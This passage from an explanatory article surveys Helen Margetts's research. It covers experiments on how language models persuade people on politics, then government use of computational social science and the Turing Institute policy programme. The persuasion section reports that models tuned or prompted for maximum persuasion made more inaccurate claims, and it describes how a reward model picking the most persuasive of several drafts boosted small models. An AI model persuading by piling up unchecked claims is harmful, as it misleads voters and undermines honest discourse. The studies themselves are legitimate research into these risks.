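Larger models might still be more persuasive even if tailoring adds little. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which Margetts also co-authored, compared 24 models of very different sizes. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten American policy issues, and 25,982 American adults read one message or none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points.

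Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. The team had planned to estimate a logarithmic relationship, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, and found a gain of about 2.9 points. A curve that flattens sooner fitted the data slightly better, and implies that a model ten times larger than the biggest one tested would gain less than one point. A model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) was about as persuasive as the leading models of the time, which are thought to be vastly larger. Small models failed mostly because they wrote incoherently or wandered off the subject. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference, and the leading models already wrote coherently every time.

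That result applies to a single message from a model not trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* also published that year, studied conversations and included models trained to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model's size, its training after the initial training on large amounts of text, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

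| What changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Size | Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Later training by the developer | March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Later training for persuasion | Open models with a program choosing their replies | 2.3 points |
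| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" (in substance) instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | Information about the participant instead of none | 0.4 points |

The program that chose replies was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people with modest means from obtaining persuasive software.

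Personalisation helped this time, so the earlier null result partly reflected the limits of that experiment. But the gain was small, even though a conversation gives a model many more chances to use information about a person.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and many of these were wrong. About 81% of all claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

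Falsehood itself does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed to produce many claims runs out of well-founded ones and makes false ones. The researchers also did not vary the number of claims on its own. An instruction to use evidence may also change an argument's tone and structure, which could account for some of the effect.

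Machine learning is both tool and subject here, because the team used language models to find and rate 466,769 claims, too many to check by hand. On a sample, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models could still make consistent mistakes about one kind of claim, just as the hate speech classifiers had trouble with negation despite a good overall score.

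### Against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Margetts and her co-authors compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, but the models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The models also outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the model that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results.

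The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally a model sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. So the advantage came from how much argument the models could deliver, and it is unclear how they would do in speech, which is much slower. The debaters and canvassers were also strangers to the participants, and a friend might be more persuasive.

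### From opinions to votes

Most of these experiments measure what people say immediately after reading a message or finishing a chat. A voter may agree with a party's policy and still vote for another party, or not vote at all. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues therefore measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Their team overlapped with Margetts's but did not include her. They recruited 14,779 British adults, and language models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about something non-political.

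The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing from information was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions shifted mainly among those who did not. The team found no correlation between the two effects, but it had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate one. Even so, ranking techniques by their effect on opinion is a poor guide to which will make people act. Petitions are also an easy case, since signing takes a minute and no opponent is asking for the same signature.

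The results for donations were similar. In the contest with human experts, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although some of the canvassers' colleagues had raised money for that charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

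Changes in opinion lasted somewhat longer. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a reasonable reply to a common suspicion about survey experiments, though only about a seventh of the models' original effect remained.

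Participants in these experiments also hear only one side, whereas opponents in a campaign would respond and might attack the chatbot as well as its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such an attack on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economic policy. Telling them that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting the belief, so most of the effect remained. The experiment did not include a rival chatbot arguing the other side.

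The largest uncertainty is whether people would have these conversations outside a study. The participants had chosen to take part and were paid. If a campaign could interest one voter in twenty, the effects measured in 2026 would move average opinion across the electorate by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. Margetts raised this problem in an interview about the microtargeting study, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). She said the experiment had people's full attention, but online "people prefer shopping to politics".

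Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the *Levers* paper. They add that participants could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet stayed for seven on average. That suggests people find such conversations engaging once they have started, but not that they would start one. The doubt had weakened by 2026, because hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week and some were already asking them about politics. A campaign may not need to attract voters to its own chatbot if they bring their questions to one they already use. Researchers would need records held by the chatbot companies to find out how often such conversations change anyone's mind.

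## Computational methods in policymaking and the Turing Institute programme

Governments have always kept records on the people they deal with, but for a long time they could not analyse them. Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who ran the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme together, explain why in the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Science for Policy* (Bertoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2023). A clerk could find one person's paper file but could not look for patterns across thousands of files, and the large computer systems that replaced the files from the 1950s onwards were no better at this. Policymakers relied on official statistics and annual surveys instead. The chapter describes five tasks for which policymakers could now use computational social science: detection, measurement, prediction, causal explanation and simulation.

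### Five tasks for government

Detection means noticing behaviour that may call for a response. For example, software can search financial records for transactions that look fraudulent. Social media regulators need similar tools to find hate speech and scams.

Measurement is often harder than it sounds. Local authorities have often paid contractors to stand at park entrances and count visitors. Data from phone apps could count visitors continuously, but would miss people who leave their phones at home. Britain's consumer price index depends on staff collecting prices in shops in 141 places, which became difficult when shops closed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

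Prediction helps an agency decide where to look first. The US Food and Drug Administration uses machine learning to rank reports about medicines by how likely they are to contain important safety information, so that staff can read the most likely ones first. In 2018, about 15% of British local authorities were using data science to make predictions. Margetts and Dorobantu accept Susan Athey's point that many such uses of prediction also require knowledge of causes.

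They call causal explanation "etiology", a medical term for the causes of a disease. Governments can investigate causes by using natural experiments or by running experiments, such as sending taxpayers differently worded letters and comparing how many pay on time.

Simulation lets policymakers test a measure before they introduce it. Thomas Schelling's segregation model used no real data, but recent agent-based models use it. Rob Axtell has built a model of the American private sector in which 120 million software agents form six million firms. The United Nations Development Programme has been testing a model by Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda that helps developing countries decide which areas, such as health, education or transport, to prioritise to meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Simulation suits this problem because progress in one area may depend on another. Sick children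 miss school, for example, so a health budget can affect exam results, and separate forecasts for each department would not capture this effect. But the results are difficult to check because a country cannot go through the same decade again with a different budget.

### What commuters learned from a Tube strike

The chapter's best example of causal explanation comes from the London Underground. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records from Transport for London to test whether people returned to their old routes afterwards.

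Each card has its own number, so the three economists could follow the same card from 19 January to 15 February. They selected 18,113 cards whose holders had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. A commuter's "usual journey" was the one between the stations they had used most often before the strike.

Some people change their route in any fortnight, strike or no strike. The economists therefore compared commuters who had departed from their usual journey during the strike with those who had not, a method called difference-in-differences:

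effect of disruption = (change among disrupted commuters) − (change among the others)

After the strike, the probability of making the usual journey was 6.8 percentage points lower than before among the disrupted commuters and 1.1 points lower among the others, so the estimated effect is the difference, 5.7 points. Among people who had never varied their journey before the strike, the share using a different route on the last working day in the data was 5.4 points higher in the disrupted group. The handbook's "1 in 20" figure comes from this result, although Margetts and Dorobantu describe it as the share of passengers who changed their journey at all, many of whom then kept the new one.

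The figure is less certain than it seems because commuters counted as disrupted if they took a different route, and people who readily change route during a strike may also do so at other times. When the economists instead defined disruption by whether a commuter's usual station closed, which commuters could not control, the 5.7-point effect fell to 0.9 points and the 5.4-point difference to 2.6. They prefer the higher figures because closures at interchange stations, which the card records do not show, also disrupted many people. The data also end six working days after the strike, too soon to know whether people had changed their route permanently.

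Larcom and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the strike probably saved commuters time overall. Disrupted commuters lost an average of 4.5 minutes per journey, or 18 minutes over two days of commuting. Afterwards their journeys were about 20 seconds shorter on average than they would otherwise have been, including those of commuters who did not switch. At 40 seconds a day, they would make up the lost time in 27 working days. However, more than half of the estimated saving comes from undisrupted commuters' journeys getting slower. The method assumes that the disrupted commuters would have slowed down just as much without the strike.

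The study also suggests why people had been using poor routes. The Tube map distorts distances, and the effect was generally stronger among commuters in areas where the distortion is greatest. People on slower lines were also more likely to switch. Many commuters seem to have settled for a route that was good enough because they did not know of a better one.

Margetts and Dorobantu suggest that planners could count such benefits when deciding, for example, whether to close a whole line for urgent repairs. But if people lacked information, telling them about better routes would be a cheaper remedy. The strike cannot show whether that would work, and some commuters had probably already ignored online journey planners.

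### When the records are biased

A program trained on past decisions learns any bias in them. Margetts and Dorobantu give the example of software that helps judges and learns from earlier judgments. Suppose, similarly, that investigators in a benefits office have checked claims from one district twice as often as claims from elsewhere. They will have found more fraud there even if claimants everywhere are equally honest. A program that learns from the number of frauds found in each district will send them back there, and their next records will be even more lopsided.

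An analyst could use the same records to expose the problem, by showing that the district had received twice as many checks and that each check was no more likely to uncover fraud. Margetts and Dorobantu regard this as one of the field's main opportunities, because bias in human decisions often goes unseen until someone analyses many decisions together. But the records cannot show fraud in claims that nobody checked, so the office would also have to investigate some claims at random.

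They complain that computational social scientists have paid far more attention to technique than to ethics. A 2021 special issue of *Nature* on the field mentioned ethics and responsible innovation only once, in the editorial, and none of its articles focused on the subject. One of those articles was the paper on explanation and prediction that Margetts wrote with Jake Hofman and others, so the criticism applies to her own work.

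AI carries higher stakes in government than in business. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) notes that public bodies allocate resources and protect rights, and argues for AI developed specifically for them. Responsibility is also harder to trace. She told Pearson that if a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the fault might lie with the company that built it, the one that deployed it or the one that made the underlying language model. Nearly 100 British regulators have to deal with such questions. She also worried that people with good internet access and enough money for the best models would gain most from AI, while others would see it mainly as a threat.

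### A disappointing pandemic

Covid-19 should have been an ideal opportunity for these methods, since governments urgently needed to know what people were doing and what effect interventions would have. But many governments introduced measures with no real evidence of what they would achieve. Margetts and Dorobantu found the use of the methods "disappointing" and give three reasons for it.

Many countries lacked detailed, up-to-date data. In Britain, they write, figures for Covid-19 deaths took weeks to become available. Economic officials did not know in detail which industries would suffer most, so they offered all of them the same support, including delivery and technology companies that were benefiting from the pandemic.

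Modellers also worked on one policy area at a time. Some tracked the virus and others the economy, although each affected the other. Ministers spoke of a trade-off between public health and economic recovery, but had no model for finding the best balance. Some economic models also failed in unexpected conditions. Models of commodity prices, for instance, did not allow for oil prices below zero, which occurred in April 2020.

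The remaining reason was organisational. Large departments have few incentives to share data and little tradition of sharing technical solutions. Officials who need to identify vulnerable people, for example, usually ask for help inside their own department, even if another has already solved the problem.

The Tube study did not face this obstacle, because a single organisation ran the network, held all the records and gave them to the researchers. Even so, the working paper appeared nineteen months after the strike. That delay is no problem for a study of commuting habits, but it would have been far too long in a pandemic.

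### Can better methods fix an organisational problem?

In *Resilient government requires data science reform* (2022), Margetts, Dorobantu and the mathematician Ben MacArthur argue that the trouble goes back to the 1980s, when many governments began to adopt business methods and put saving money first. These governments broke up large departments and contracted out much of their technology. The contracts, along with privacy laws, made it harder to move data around government, and the civil service lost technical skills.

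However, the remedies they propose are mostly methods. They want governments to make better use of sparse data, for example by applying what a model has learned about one region to another with less data. They also want citizens to have a say in how officials collect data, because people who distrust the process may not cooperate.

For problems that cross departments, they recommend an "ensemble", a set of models with different assumptions whose results analysts combine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention forecast Covid-19 cases and deaths this way. An ensemble could partly get around departments' reluctance to share data, because each department could train a model on its own data and pass on only the results. Each department would still have to agree to take part. An ensemble also couldn't determine how much economic damage a country should accept to prevent a given number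 of deaths, which is a political choice.

They also prefer causal models to black boxes "no matter how accurate". They argue that a model that only finds patterns should not determine policy or inform high-stakes decisions. This is stricter than the handbook chapter's position on prediction.

All this could help government make better use of its data, but a department that gains nothing from sharing its data would still have no reason to start. The authors say that reform will need public investment, citizens' support and close cooperation between data scientists, subject experts and decision-makers. However, they found this cooperation missing during the pandemic.

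Stefaan Verhulst of New York University is more sceptical about what the field has achieved. In the next chapter of Bertoni and colleagues' handbook, he warns that hype can exceed reality and sees a "chasm" between what computational social science could do and what it is doing. He lists 20 obstacles, including access to data, how organisations govern it and how universities organise research. He wants to remove these obstacles, so he disagrees with Margetts more about what the field has achieved than about its promise.

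Margetts remains optimistic. In *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, she, Dorobantu and Bright argue that the newest technologies can succeed where 25 years of digital government in Britain fell short. But if the earlier projects failed for organisational reasons, new software could easily fail for the same reasons. She seems aware of this. When Pearson asked her about the Labour government's plans, she praised its new central digital team but said that ministers needed to build expertise across the public sector and among regulators. She complained that discussion always focused on the productivity gains and not on what government would have to invest to get them.

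### The Turing programme

The public policy programme was her attempt to supply some of that expertise from outside. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), it began in May 2018 with three aims: to work with policymakers on long-standing problems, to develop ethical foundations for using data in policy, and to make government a leader in technology again, as it had been when it adopted large computer systems in the 1960s. The following year, she and Dorobantu published "Rethink government with AI" in *Nature*, on how AI might improve public services and policymaking.

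The programme grew to more than 55 full-time researchers and worked with over 100 public organisations, according to LSE (2025). Its best-documented products include two practical guides. In 2019 the Turing published David Leslie's guide to the ethics and safety of AI in the public sector. In 2020 it produced a guide to explaining decisions made with AI, together with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. Margetts and Dorobantu report that departments and agencies across the UK use both. The programme also led the Turing's work on the AI Standards Hub, which shares knowledge about technical standards for AI. LSE says the programme's research also informed the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on harmful online content, but does not specify which parts.

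It is much harder to tell whether any of this improved public services. The number of partner organisations shows only the programme's reach, and a department can adopt a guide without making fairer decisions. Margetts's own standard would require a comparison, for example between similar offices that did and did not follow the guidance.

She led the programme until June 2025. The following month Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair asking it to make defence and national security its main focus. Margetts gave Pearson no reason for leaving, and the timing is not evidence that the change of direction led her to leave.

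The institute's public message has moved away from the aims of 2018. In October 2026, its chief executive, George Williamson, argued that Britain needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The following month, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that an academic review had found the institute on the right course after a turbulent period.

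### A new institute at LSE

Some of the programme's leading people have since moved to LSE. Dorobantu joined its Data Science Institute in September 2025, when Margetts was already a visiting professor and adviser there. Florian Ostmann, who had led the work on the AI Standards Hub, followed in March 2026 with his colleague Chris Thomas (LSE, 2026).

In the blog post *Why AI needs social science*, Dorobantu and Margetts (September 2025) argue that social science should help to shape AI because people are at the centre of it. They also argue that AI could transform social science as it has the natural sciences. In 2013 Margetts mainly wanted social scientists to learn from computing, but she now wants each field to influence the other.

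The experiments on political persuasion give some support to this. They used language models to study people, and developers could learn from their findings on the accuracy of persuasive models. But the researchers mostly tested models that companies had already built. Social scientists would have more influence if they could take part in decisions about training, which would require the companies' cooperation.

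In June 2026 LSE made Margetts a professor in its Department of Government and director of the Data Science Institute, with Dorobantu as co-director. Their task is to turn the institute into a Global Institute for Technology and Society. LSE wants the new institute to inform what AI can do, study and shape AI's effects, and use AI for discoveries in social science (LSE, 2026). Margetts is also finishing her seventh book, *AI and Digital Era Governance*, on how digital change affects what governments can do.

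The institute chose work as the subject of its first annual Global Forum on AI and the social sciences, scheduled for 16 and 17 September 2026 in partnership with the International Labour Organization. LSE's *About the Global Forum 2026* described planned reviews of the evidence on how AI affects employment and job quality, and of possible government responses. Margetts had already told Pearson that she expected AI to take over parts of people's jobs, such as doctors' paperwork, more often than whole jobs.
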